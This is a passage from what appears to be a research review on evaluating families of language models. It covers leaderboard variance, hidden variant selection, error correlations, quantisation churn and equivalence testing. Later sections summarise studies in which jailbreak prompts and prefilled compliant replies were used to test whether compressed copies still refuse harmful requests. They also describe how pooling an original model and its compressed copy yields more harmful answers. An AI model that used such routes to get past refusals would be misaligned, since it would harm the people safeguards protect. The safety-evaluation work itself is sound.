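Hardy and colleagues also took the scores of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and estimated how much of the variance was associated with each recorded feature.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% |
| Contributor (who submitted the model, and how well they documented it) | 9% |
| Architecture | 4% |
| Deployment type (for example chat model or merge) | 2% |
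| Combinations of these features | 27% |
| Residual | 15% |

The 43% arises because some benchmarks are harder than others for all models, so it does not measure any model's ability. The residual 15% is variation that the analysis could not assign to a recorded feature or to most combinations of features. The analysis had no separate term for an individual model's ability, so the residual will include part of that ability as well as noise.

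Architecture accounts for about 7% of the variance that remains after removing differences between benchmarks, and the contributor accounts for about 15%. A family average based on architecture alone would therefore predict a member's score poorly. Knowing the contributor helps more, but it does not explain why one contributor's models do better, because the category combines the effects of training data, tuning methods and record-keeping.

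The analysis also gives reason to doubt that a scaling law from one group of models applies to another. The slope of scores against size varied between groups by almost as much as the average slope itself. The slope for the general factor was far more stable. Using a slope from other families to predict a larger model's raw score is therefore riskier than using one to predict its general ability.

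The top of the ranking was especially sensitive to the choice of score. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the published average, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. An aggregate score based on a family's best member depends on this part of the ranking.

### Counting families instead of models

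Many leaderboard entries are fine-tunes, merges or compressed copies of a few base models. Counting them as independent makes an estimate look more precise than it is, a problem Hardy and colleagues call pseudo-replication. If a method overestimates one Llama fine-tune, it will probably overestimate others too, so a hundred such models provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones.

Suppose an evaluator tests $m$ members from each of $F$ families, and a share $\rho$ of the variance in the prediction errors lies between families. The average error is then only as precise as it would be with this many unrelated models:

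$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{F\,m}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

With $\rho$ = 0.5, a hundred models from five families count as 9.5 unrelated models, while a hundred from twenty families count as 33. Testing 2,000 members of each of the five families would raise the figure only to 10, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $F/\rho$. If $\rho$ were 0.79, the between-provider share that Turkel and colleagues found for ability on Roblox tasks, five families would count as at most about 6.3 unrelated models.

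The held-out-family test by Bowyer and colleagues covered more than 130 models but only five families. Even if those families had been a random sample and the method had worked well on each, it could still fail on up to 45% of all families under the zero-failure bound. Zheng and Yang's results also depended on five families. On WinoGrande, they found a significant excess of reversals only when they left out the Mistral models, so a single family can change a conclusion.

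A simulation in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) gives an idea of how many families a validation study might need. The paper proposes a way to score how well AI systems adjust their advice as circumstances change. The simulation tested whether adding these scores to a capability score would improve predictions of how good a system's decisions are. Each simulated study had 6, 8, 10 or 12 families of two systems each, and systems in the same family shared half of the variance in their traits. Piran predicted each family from the others, as in a held-out-family test.

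Piran measured improvement with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). In 500 simulated studies per setting, a moderate improvement of 0.027 was detected 51% of the time with eight families and 74% of the time with twelve. A smaller improvement of 0.017 was detected only 36% of the time, even with twelve families. All the studies used 192 scenarios per system, and Piran notes that more test runs cannot replace independent families.

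These percentages come from invented data and a simplified analysis, so they don't establish how many families a study should test. But they show that a study can collect thousands of answers and still have only about a 50% chance of detecting a real effect. A study that finds no difference between families may simply have tested too few of them.

### Checking whether an aggregate exposes the worst member

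The four leaderboard studies above measure capability, so they cannot show whether an aggregate score would reveal a dangerous member. To check this directly, an evaluator could test every member of a family for harmful answers, hide most of the results, calculate the aggregate from the rest, and see whether it gave any warning of the worst member.

In Case 2 of the invented five-member family, the rates are 0%, 0%, 0%, 1% and 9%. Suppose the evaluator samples three members at random and raises an alarm if their mean exceeds 2.5%. Six of the ten possible samples trigger the alarm, an apparent detection rate of 60%. All six include E, the member with the 9% rate, whose own result already breaks the 5% limit. In the four samples without E, the mean is at most 0.33%, so there is no alarm.

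A fair check would count only the trials in which the worst member was hidden. The aggregate could pass this check if the danger left some trace in that member's relatives, for example if a weakness in the base model slightly raised every member's rate. A danger that came from one person's fine-tuning data might leave no trace in them.

Using the highest measured rate as the aggregate instead of the mean would not solve this, since it also covers only the tested members. It is also biased upward, because the highest of several noisy results is often high partly by luck. Piran simulated the opposite case, a score equal to the lowest of several components. When the lowest components were nearly tied, the estimate was 0.55 points too low on a 100-point scale with 24 scenarios per subject area, and 0.04 points too low with 96. Longer tests can therefore reduce the bias, but they provide no information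 about the untested members.

Such a study would also need many families, because testing all 1,000 members of one family would be expensive and would still provide only one worst member to look for. To claim with 95% confidence that the aggregate misses the worst member in at most 5% of families, the evaluator would need to test 59 randomly chosen families and find that the aggregate gave a warning in every one.

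## How alike the members of a family are on public leaderboards

A leaderboard lists only the models that developers submit. If a developer tested many variants in private and submitted the best, the published score is the highest in that family, and luck has probably raised it. The size of this effect depends on how alike the variants are, so researchers who wanted to correct for it compared related models question by question to measure their similarity. These measurements also help show when one member of a family can stand in for another.

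### The 27 variants of Llama 4

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model then converts the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined votes from January to March 2025 and found 27 private variants that Meta was testing shortly before it released Llama 4. It also found ten private variants from Google, and another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

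Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores still benefits from the noise.

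The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Only the part of the gain that comes from luck is an error, since variants can also differ in real quality, as LMArena points out in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. LMArena adds that helping a developer find the best variant is part of a benchmark's job.

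Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, still lets developers test several variants before a release. Under its April 2026 policy, it marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model collects enough fresh votes, a remedy that is not available to a benchmark with a fixed set of questions.

### Why similar variants gain less from selection

Suppose a developer tests $k$ equally good variants. Each score has a standard error of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two variants have a correlation of $\rho$. Each error then has a shared part, which moves all the scores up or down together, and a part that belongs to one variant alone. Picking the highest score favours variants with a lucky individual part, but it can't do anything about the shared part. On average, the winner's score is too high by

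$$\sigma\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.0 for 27 draws. With a standard error of 0.5 points, the best of 27 variants would score 1.0 point too high if their errors were unrelated, 0.7 points too high at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.3 points too high at 0.9. If the errors were identical, picking the best would gain nothing.

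On Chatbot Arena, each variant gets different prompts and different voters, so the chance errors in variants' scores are only weakly correlated. Yang and Chen estimated this correlation for five pairs of models from the same provider and found values close to zero. On a fixed benchmark, all variants answer the same questions, so the correlation can be high.

### The sensitivity curve

Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tested or how strongly the variants' scores correlate, so they can't correct a published score directly. Yang and Chen instead calculate how much hidden selection a published lead could withstand. They divide the model's lead over one fixed competitor by the lead's standard error to get $z$. With no selection, a $z$ above 1.645 counts as evidence of a real advantage at the 5% level. Selection raises that threshold, but by less when the variants are more alike.

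The table shows the threshold for 27 hidden variants whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the competitor's. The last column shows the method's result for the top model on the original Open LLM Leaderboard, which led by about one point and had a $z$ of 2.61.

| Assumed correlation between variants | $z$ needed with 27 variants | Same threshold as this many independent variants | Hidden variants the top model's lead withstands |
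|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 2.90 | 27 | 11 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 | 13 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 | 17 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 | 30 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 | 165 |

The first row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of variants and is valid however their scores correlate. Plotting the last column against the assumed correlation gives the sensitivity curve, which does not estimate how many variants the developer tested. A reader who believes that the variants' scores correlate at 0.56 or more can conclude that the lead is good evidence if the developer tested at most 17 variants.

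A lead that passes the threshold shows that at least one of the developer's variants is truly better than the competitor, but that variant may not be the published one. If the threshold is calculated with the true standard error, it also keeps the overall chance of endorsing a published model that is no better than its competitor to 5% or less.

### Correlations within and between families

To find plausible values for the correlation, Yang and Chen looked at families whose members are all public. They asked how the scores would have changed if the benchmarks had drawn different questions from the same source. Two models' scores would have moved together if the models solve the same questions, which is different from having similar scores. If one model solves 60 of 100 questions and another solves the same 60 plus ten more, their answers have a correlation of 0.80, although their scores are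 ten points apart.

The data came from the original Open LLM Leaderboard and covered 395 models on 28,659 questions from six benchmarks. Yang and Chen picked out 12 families of three to eight models, requiring the members of each to come from the same organisation and share a series name. The average correlation within a family ranged from 0.658 to 0.855, with a median of 0.707. The least similar pair within any family had a correlation of 0.565, and some near-copies reached 0.985.

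Models from different providers had a correlation of about 0.50, or 0.60 when they were equally accurate. Much of the similarity within a family therefore also exists between unrelated models, because some questions are hard for almost every model. Belonging to the same family raises the correlation between two equally accurate models by only about 0.1.

The 12 families are mostly hobbyists' fine-tunes of a few older base models, so Yang and Chen also took a wider census from the leaderboard's second version. They grouped models into 45 families by the base model that uploaders had declared, and used only the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The median family had an average correlation of 0.746, close to the first result. But the middle half of the families ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, and 17 of the 45 contained a pair below 0.56. The census covered at most six members of each family, and about a tenth of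 the models Yang and Chen tried to include had missing or unusable results. Full families would contain more pairs, some of which would probably be less alike.

How alike two members of a family are also depends on how they are related. When Yang and Chen pooled all questions, successive versions in a series correlated at about 0.78, but base models correlated with their instruction-following versions at only 0.44 to 0.65. The lowest value was for Google's Gemma 7B, whose two versions were no more alike than many pairs of models from different companies.

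### Variants made for the purpose

Yang and Chen also trained 80 variants of their own, so they knew exactly how the members of each family differed. Most were adapters trained to imitate example answers, with planned differences in training data, adapter size, training length and random seed. One set of ten used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Yang and Chen tested all the variants on MMLU and GSM8K.

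| Base model | Training | Variants | Median correlation, all questions pooled | Median correlation of the two-benchmark average | Least similar pair on that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adapters | 20 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | Adapters | 20 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adapters | 20 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adapters, DPO | 10 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
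| Qwen2.5-1.5B | All weights | 5 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Adapters | 5 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The preference-trained variants stayed much more alike than the others. Yang and Chen attribute this to DPO changing the base model very little, and the variants' MMLU scores did stay within about 0.2 points of each other. But the comparison doesn't isolate DPO's effect, because those ten variants also trained on different data, for at most 1,000 steps instead of 2,000, and all had the same adapter size. Among the 20 ordinary adapters of the same base model, pairs with different adapter sizes were slightly less alike.

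Random chance in training accounts for much of the difference between variants. Nine pairs of those 20 adapters differed only in the random seed, yet their pooled correlation was about 0.90, almost the same as for the whole set. Repeating a training run with the same data and settings but a different seed will therefore produce a model that gets somewhat different questions right.

### One family with three correlations

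In every row of the table, the pooled correlation is higher than the correlation of the average score. Yang and Chen examined this gap most closely in the five Qwen2.5-1.5B variants with all weights retrained. Pooling the questions gave a median correlation of 0.89, while the plain average of the two benchmark results, which is the score a leaderboard would rank, gave 0.46.

The cause is that the benchmarks differ in length. MMLU has more than ten times as many questions as GSM8K. A score's sampling variance is inversely proportional to the number of questions, so GSM8K's score has about ten times the sampling variance of MMLU's. GSM8K has under 9% of the questions but contributes about 91% of the ranked average's sampling variance, because the average counts both benchmarks equally.

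The five variants mostly agreed about which MMLU questions they could solve, with a correlation of 0.94, but much less about GSM8K, at 0.40. Weighting these figures by their shares of the variance gives roughly 0.91 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.94 = 0.45. Weighting them by the number of questions gives about 0.89. (Correlations do not average exactly like this in general, but here the shortcut comes close to both results.)

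Yang and Chen then changed the assumption about how chance enters by redrawing whole subjects from MMLU's 57 instead of individual questions. Some imaginary versions of the test therefore contained more law and others more physics. The correlation of the ranked average jumped to 0.92. The variants were strong and weak in the same subjects, so changing the mix of subjects moved all of their scores together, and MMLU now contributed 87% of the variance.

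The family has no single "true" correlation, so which of the three figures to use depends on the purpose. The pooled figure is wrong for hidden selection on a leaderboard, because nobody ranks models by it. The choice between 0.46 and 0.92 depends on whether the reader wants to generalise to new questions in the same subjects or to a new mix of subjects. An evaluator who reports that the members of a family are "90% alike" therefore has to specify the score and the kind of chance variation for the figure to be usable.

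### Why the guarantee needs the least similar pair

In real families, some pairs of models are more alike than others, and using the average correlation in the formula can underestimate how much too high the best score will be. Suppose a developer has 99 identical copies of a model and one equally good variant whose errors are unrelated to theirs. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.98, because nearly all the pairs are two identical copies. With that value, the formula predicts that the best score will be too high by 0.35 standard errors. But the developer has two independent attempts, and the best of two is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average.

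Slepian's inequality makes the lowest pairwise correlation safe to use. If every pair of variants has a correlation of at least $\rho$, the highest score is no more likely to pass any given threshold than it would be if every pair had a correlation of exactly $\rho$. In the example the lowest correlation is zero, which gives a valid but far too cautious bound of 2.5 standard errors.

Yang and Chen tested both the average and the lowest correlation by simulating selection in four public families on each of six benchmarks, at four thresholds. The average correlation gave too low an error rate in 4 of the 96 cases, all from one family of eight models on the same benchmark. The lowest correlation never failed by more than chance could explain. But nobody outside the company can measure the lowest correlation in a hidden family, and the lowest value in a small public family is a poor substitute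 because larger families have more pairs.

### The audit of 394 claims

Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 claims that one model on the original Open LLM Leaderboard beats a neighbouring model from another provider. The median $z$ was 0.17, and only three claims had a $z$ above 1.645, so the other 391 lacked statistical support even assuming no selection. Under the assumption of 27 hidden variants with a correlation of at least 0.56, the method supported none of the three. The Bonferroni correction still supported one, but its two models were so similar that the correlation model did not apply.

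The first-placed model's lead of about one point holds up if the developer tested five variants, but not if it tested 20. To support the lead with 27 variants, every pair would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 once the calculation allows for error in its other inputs. The highest minimum pairwise correlation in any of the 12 public families was 0.79, which meets the first threshold but not the second. By contrast, the fourth-placed model's lead on the leaderboard's second version had a $z$ of 3.01 and passed every version of the test.

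Neighbouring ranks are the hardest comparison a leaderboard can offer, but for most of them ordinary noise is a bigger problem than hidden selection.

The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, not from the leaderboard in the audit, and Yang and Chen present it as a scenario. Public records show that 68% of the organisations on the Open LLM Leaderboard submitted at least two models and 3% submitted at least 27, but private tests leave no public record. All the correlations come from public models or the researchers' own variants, and none come from a leading company's private families. The guarantee also requires the developer to have fixed its variants in advance. It does not cover a developer that keeps training new variants in response to their benchmark scores, as developers may well do.

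### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how alike two models are by counting how often they chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both answered wrongly. It covers 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford, and 349 on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The Open LLM Leaderboard data overlaps with Yang and Chen's, so the HELM results are more independent evidence.

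On HELM, pairs of models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Comparisons between pairs are more informative. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more.

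More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. If that trend has continued, family labels may now be less useful for predicting a model's mistakes. The labels can also be incomplete. A Google model and a model from the company Writer picked the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

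*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar behaviour in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the agreement may come from training data that revealed the outcomes. The measure also inflates the agreement. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors.

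### Letting one member stand for another

Suppose two models each fail 30% of the questions on a test, and their answers have a correlation of $\rho$. The chance that the second model fails a question that the first one failed is $0.3 + 0.7\rho$. At a correlation of 0.75, about the median for pooled questions in the 12 public families, that chance is 82%. For models from different providers, at 0.50, it is 65%. A relative's mistakes are therefore a useful guide to where an untested member is likely to fail, but the untested member would also fail about 7.5% of the questions that its relative solved. Compressed copies can likewise fail some questions that their originals solved and solve others that their originals failed, while the total scores stay the same.

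But this calculation assumes that both models fail equally often, which correlations can't establish. Among Yang and Chen's small Qwen models, the base model solved 63% of GSM8K, while its fine-tuned variants solved between 14% and 41%. Their pooled correlations were still around 0.85 to 0.89, because MMLU supplied most of the questions and the variants' scores on it barely differed. Anyone who used the base model's result for a variant because of these correlations would have overestimated the variant's maths score by at least 22 points.

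None of these studies measured harmful answers, so the correlations cannot support a claim about the harmful-answer rate of an untested member.

Shared mistakes also make models in the same family poor backups for each other. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model from a pool of 20, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a person whom one model wrongly rejects is more likely to be rejected by the others.

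The same problem affects evaluators who use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It often overrated models from its own developer even more. If one such judge grades a whole family, averaging over more members won't remove the error, since the judge may make the same mistake about all of them.

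## Compressed copies with the same average score

A compressed copy of a model usually scores within a point or two of the original, but even a copy with the same average can get different questions right, and some copies refuse harmful requests noticeably more or less often than their originals. Compression should be the easiest case for using one model's score in place of another's, because it is only meant to reproduce the original on cheaper hardware, whereas fine-tuning trains a model to do something new.

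### How quantisation works

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. With 4 bits, each weight can have only 16 values, and the model shrinks to about 4 gigabytes.

The software usually rounds the weights in small groups, for example 64 at a time. Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.8 to 0.7. Sixteen values spaced 0.1 apart cover that range, and the software rounds each weight to the nearest one, so 0.234 becomes 0.2. The copy also stores the spacing and starting point for every group, which brings the total to about 4.5 bits per weight.

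Some methods round every weight to the nearest value. Others, such as GPTQ and AWQ, first run a small calibration sample of text through the model and use the results to decide which errors to avoid. With either approach, the remaining errors slightly shift the probabilities the model gives its possible answers. This can change which answer is most probable, but only if the original top answer had a narrow lead.

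### Questions lost and gained

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed chat models with their originals question by question. Across six kinds of quantisation and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2 points, yet up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or wrong to right. The paper calls these changes flips. The share of items that flip is the churn between the two models.

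Gains and losses nearly cancel because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so compression changes those more often. This offsets the fact that a random change to a multiple-choice answer is more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers changed about one and a half to five times as often as right ones. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. If compression changes 4% of the right answers, the model loses 20. If it also changes 10% of the wrong answers, and 40% of those become correct, the model gains 20. Accuracy stays at 50%, but 40 questions have switched between right and wrong, a churn of 4%.

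Singh (2026) looked for the same pattern in public records. *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, a single-author preprint, covers 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models have 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, the copy got 34 of 198 MMLU questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and got 34 right that the original had missed.

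Most of the records cover community-made copies of models from 2023, and the rest cover one vendor's copies of Llama 3.1. The vendor's copies had about a third as much churn as the community-made ones, but their net changes were also smaller, so churn was still about five times the net change.

That ratio depends partly on test length. On a 200-item task with 12% churn and no real change in ability, luck alone would typically produce a net change of about 1.7 points. A longer test would reduce the net change and so increase the ratio. The records are also not a random sample, because a comparison exists only if someone published results for both the original and the copy.

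### Two 4-bit versions of one model

Someone who has decided to use a 4-bit copy still has to choose a compression method, so Singh also compared compressed copies with each other. The preprint's main example averages results over five pairs of GPTQ and AWQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B, tested on 1,000 GSM8K questions. The GPTQ copies solved 74.28% and the AWQ copies 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. But only the GPTQ copy solved 9.12% of the questions and only the AWQ copy solved another 8.54%, so the churn was 17.66%.

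The relation between the two figures is simple. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), which extends the study of flips to coding and other tasks, uses a formula that amounts to

$$\text{net change} = \text{churn} \times (2f - 1)$$

where $f$ is the share of flips that are gains. Going from GPTQ to AWQ, 48.4% of the flips are gains, which gives the net change of −0.58 points. If exactly half were gains, the net change would be zero whatever the churn.

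This is the most extreme of eight such comparisons. Its churn is about 30 times the net difference, compared with a median of about 13 times for all eight.

### Testing for equivalence

A standard significance test would find no difference between these copies. If 91 of 1,000 items change in one direction and 85 in the other, chance could easily produce that split. But that doesn't show that the copies are equally good, because a significance test based on too few questions will also miss real differences. Suppose a copy is 5 points worse than its original and the churn is 18%. With 100 questions, the significance test would miss the difference about four times in five.

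To show equivalence, the evaluator must first declare an equivalence margin $m$, the largest difference that counts as negligible. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out that the second copy is worse by $m$ or more and the other to rule out that it is better by $m$ or more. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$. A rule that lets one assessment cover a "similar" model also needs such a limit.

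The number of items this takes depends on the churn, $d$. For each item, record +1 if only the second copy is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 if they agree. If the copies are equally good overall, the variance of these numbers is $d$, so their average over $n$ items has a standard error of $\sqrt{d/n}$. The tests require the observed difference to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside each end of the range. Singh allows another 0.842 standard errors for bad luck. Setting $m$ equal to the total and solving for $n$ gives

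$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

For the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, $d$ is 0.1766. With a margin of 2 points, $m$ is 0.02 and $n$ is about 2,730, nearly three times the number of items in the experiment. With 1,000 items, the confidence interval for one pair of copies would extend about 2.2 points either side of the observed difference, so the pair would fail even if that difference were zero. With all 1,319 items of GSM8K, two equally good copies with this much churn would pass only about 7% of the time.

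Even 2,730 items are too few to give the 80% chance of passing that Singh intends when the true difference is zero. The extra 0.842 standard errors leave a 20% chance that the observed difference is too high to pass and a 20% chance that it is too low, so the chance of passing is only 60%. Raising it to 80% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which increases the requirement to about 3,780 items.

The table applies both versions to the median churn in the public records, again with a margin of 2 points and no true difference.

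| Benchmark | Median churn | Items by Singh's formula (60% chance of passing) | Items for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| MuSR | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many items, because its churn is lower. Halving the margin quadruples every number in the table. A small real difference also makes the test much harder to pass. If one version of Qwen2.5-7B were truly 1 point better than the other, it would take about 11,000 items to have an 80% chance of passing at a 2-point margin.

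### An audit of published claims

Singh also checked how well developers supported 16 claims that compression does no harm, taken from papers on compression methods, official model pages and vendors' documentation. None declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a measured result, which can't serve as a margin because the developers knew it only after the test. None of the 16 sources released item-by-item results for the tasks behind its claim, so an outsider cannot calculate the churn or run the equivalence test.

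Five of the claims came with too little information, or the wrong kind, to check whether the evaluation was large enough. Ten of the other 11 used enough items for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula. The exception, the paper that introduced GPTQ, used 1,838 items and needed 2,010. No source reported its churn, so these requirements rely on estimates from the public records. If churn were slightly lower than estimated, the GPTQ paper's 1,838 items would have been enough. Aiming for an 80% chance of passing would raise every requirement by 39%, and some of the ten might then have too few items.

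In an earlier published version of the audit, Singh counted four evaluations as too small, treating the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin. Singh later withdrew that analysis. The main problem is therefore what developers report, and the audit doesn't show that any of the claims is false.

### Copies that differ only in the calibration sample

GPTQ and AWQ both compress a model using a calibration sample, and a different sample produces a different copy. Singh compressed four models with both methods, using five random samples of web text for each model and giving both methods the same samples. Singh then tested every copy on MMLU and GSM8K and compared the methods for each model on each benchmark. In five of these eight comparisons, the better method changed with the sample.

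That is expected if the methods are about equally good. If each sample were a coin toss between them, the same method would win all five only one time in 16. Where the gap was large, the same method won every sample. On GSM8K, that gap averaged 9.7 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The result is more troubling for claims about a named member. GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in their calibration sample had GSM8K scores up to 4.8 points apart. "The 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-7B" therefore describes a group of models rather than one, and a published score for one copy may not apply to the copy that a hospital downloads.

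### Refusals after compression

These accuracy results don't measure whether a copy still refuses harmful requests. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies on the same prompts. One test used 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to see whether the model would continue it. Another used 400 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards, and let the model start its own reply. The table gives the change in the share of prompts that the model fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

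| 4-bit copy | Reply already started | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall are statistically significant. Pooling the three models hides the rise, because their combined change on that test is not significant. The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the fall doesn't mean that it became better at recognising harm.

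On prompts where the reply had already been started, the same Llama copy passed an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, even though 18.5% of its replies got a different verdict from the original's. Passing on one set of prompts therefore did not mean passing on the other.

Kaya labelled a sample of the started replies by hand. Based on these labels, Qwen2.5-3B's rise was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6 to 33, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

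To find the cause, Kaya built versions of the two affected models with errors as large as those of the 4-bit copies but in a different pattern. With shuffled errors or random noise, refusal rates rose in some versions and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero. Q4_K_M, another popular 4-bit format, did not significantly change either model's refusal rate. The changes came from the particular rounding errors in each copy, so knowing that a copy uses 4 bits is little help in predicting how its refusals will change.

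In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights on 520 harmful instructions. They used human labels for a sample of the answers to correct the automatic labels. After this correction, the originals complied with an estimated 28.0% of the instructions and the 4-bit copies with 30.6%.

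The average rise of 2.6 points describes few of the eight models well. The share of instructions that the model did not refuse changed by no more than 1.2 points in four of them and rose by 4.0 to 18.5 points in the other four. Some of those answers were harmless, so the rise in harmful answers may be smaller. The average is also less certain than its interval of 1.7 to 3.5 points suggests. The estimate is based on the assumption that answers with the same automatic labels are equally likely to be harmful whether they come from an original or a copy, and a 2.6-point difference in that likelihood could cancel the rise.

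*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger losses, but it relied on language models to judge the answers. Ten of 45 compressed copies wrote text about as good as the original's or better, but their refusal rates on harmful requests were 11 to 68 points lower. Seven of the ten were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ.

The two studies got different results for Llama-3.2-3B. The refusal rates of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies were 21 to 23 points lower than the original's. Kaya's AWQ copy complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy's compliance rate was 5 points lower. The studies used different prompts, so either the tests or the copies could explain the discrepancy.

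No single compression method is safest for every model. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared three 4-bit methods on questions chosen to be hard to answer safely. One of the methods, QUIK, produced the safest copy of Llama-3.1-8B but the least safe copy of Mistral-7B.

### When churn is harmless

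Churn may not matter to a buyer if the average stays the same. If a company uses a model to answer thousands of questions much like those in the benchmark, and every mistake is equally serious, it has no reason to care which questions the model gets wrong. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone might be enough in such a case.

Some verdicts also change simply because a model's answers are unstable. In Kaya's test with started replies, the 8-bit copies received a different verdict from the original on 3% to 10% of prompts, with no significant change in the overall rate. Abbas and colleagues gave an 8-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B the same 520 instructions in a different order, which changed how the software grouped them for processing. Although the weights were identical, 35 answers switched between refusal and non-refusal, 15 one way and 20 the other.

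The reply is sound for a claim about the family's average, provided the evaluator has shown that the averages are equal. The number of test items needed to show this rises in proportion to churn. The equality also holds only for the kind of question in the test. Dutta and colleagues found that copies with many flips did worse in open-ended conversation even when their multiple-choice accuracy had held up.

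Churn matters more when people rely on particular answers. A hospital that has checked the original model's answers to 200 questions about drug doses can't assume that a compressed copy with the same score gives the same answers. It would have to check the copy's answers too.

Someone looking for harmful answers can also exploit the differences between copies. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusals after a related kind of compression, which shrinks the model's working memory of a conversation instead of its weights. The original Mixtral model refused 37.5% of 320 harmful requests, and a 4-bit version refused 38.4%. But the compressed version complied with 19 of the 120 requests that the original had refused. Someone with access to both versions could therefore get answers to 219 requests, compared with about 200 from either version alone. Further copies that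 answer different harmful requests would add to the total without raising the average per copy.

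## Fine-tuned versions and the safety score of their base model

People who fine-tune a model usually want to change only what it knows or how it writes, and hope it will keep refusing harmful requests. In most studies so far, fine-tuned models refused fewer of those requests on average than their base models did, even when the training data was harmless. Individual fine-tuned models range from clearly safer than the base model to far less safe, so the base model's rate of harmful answers is only a rough guide to any one of them.

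### Harmless data and five random seeds

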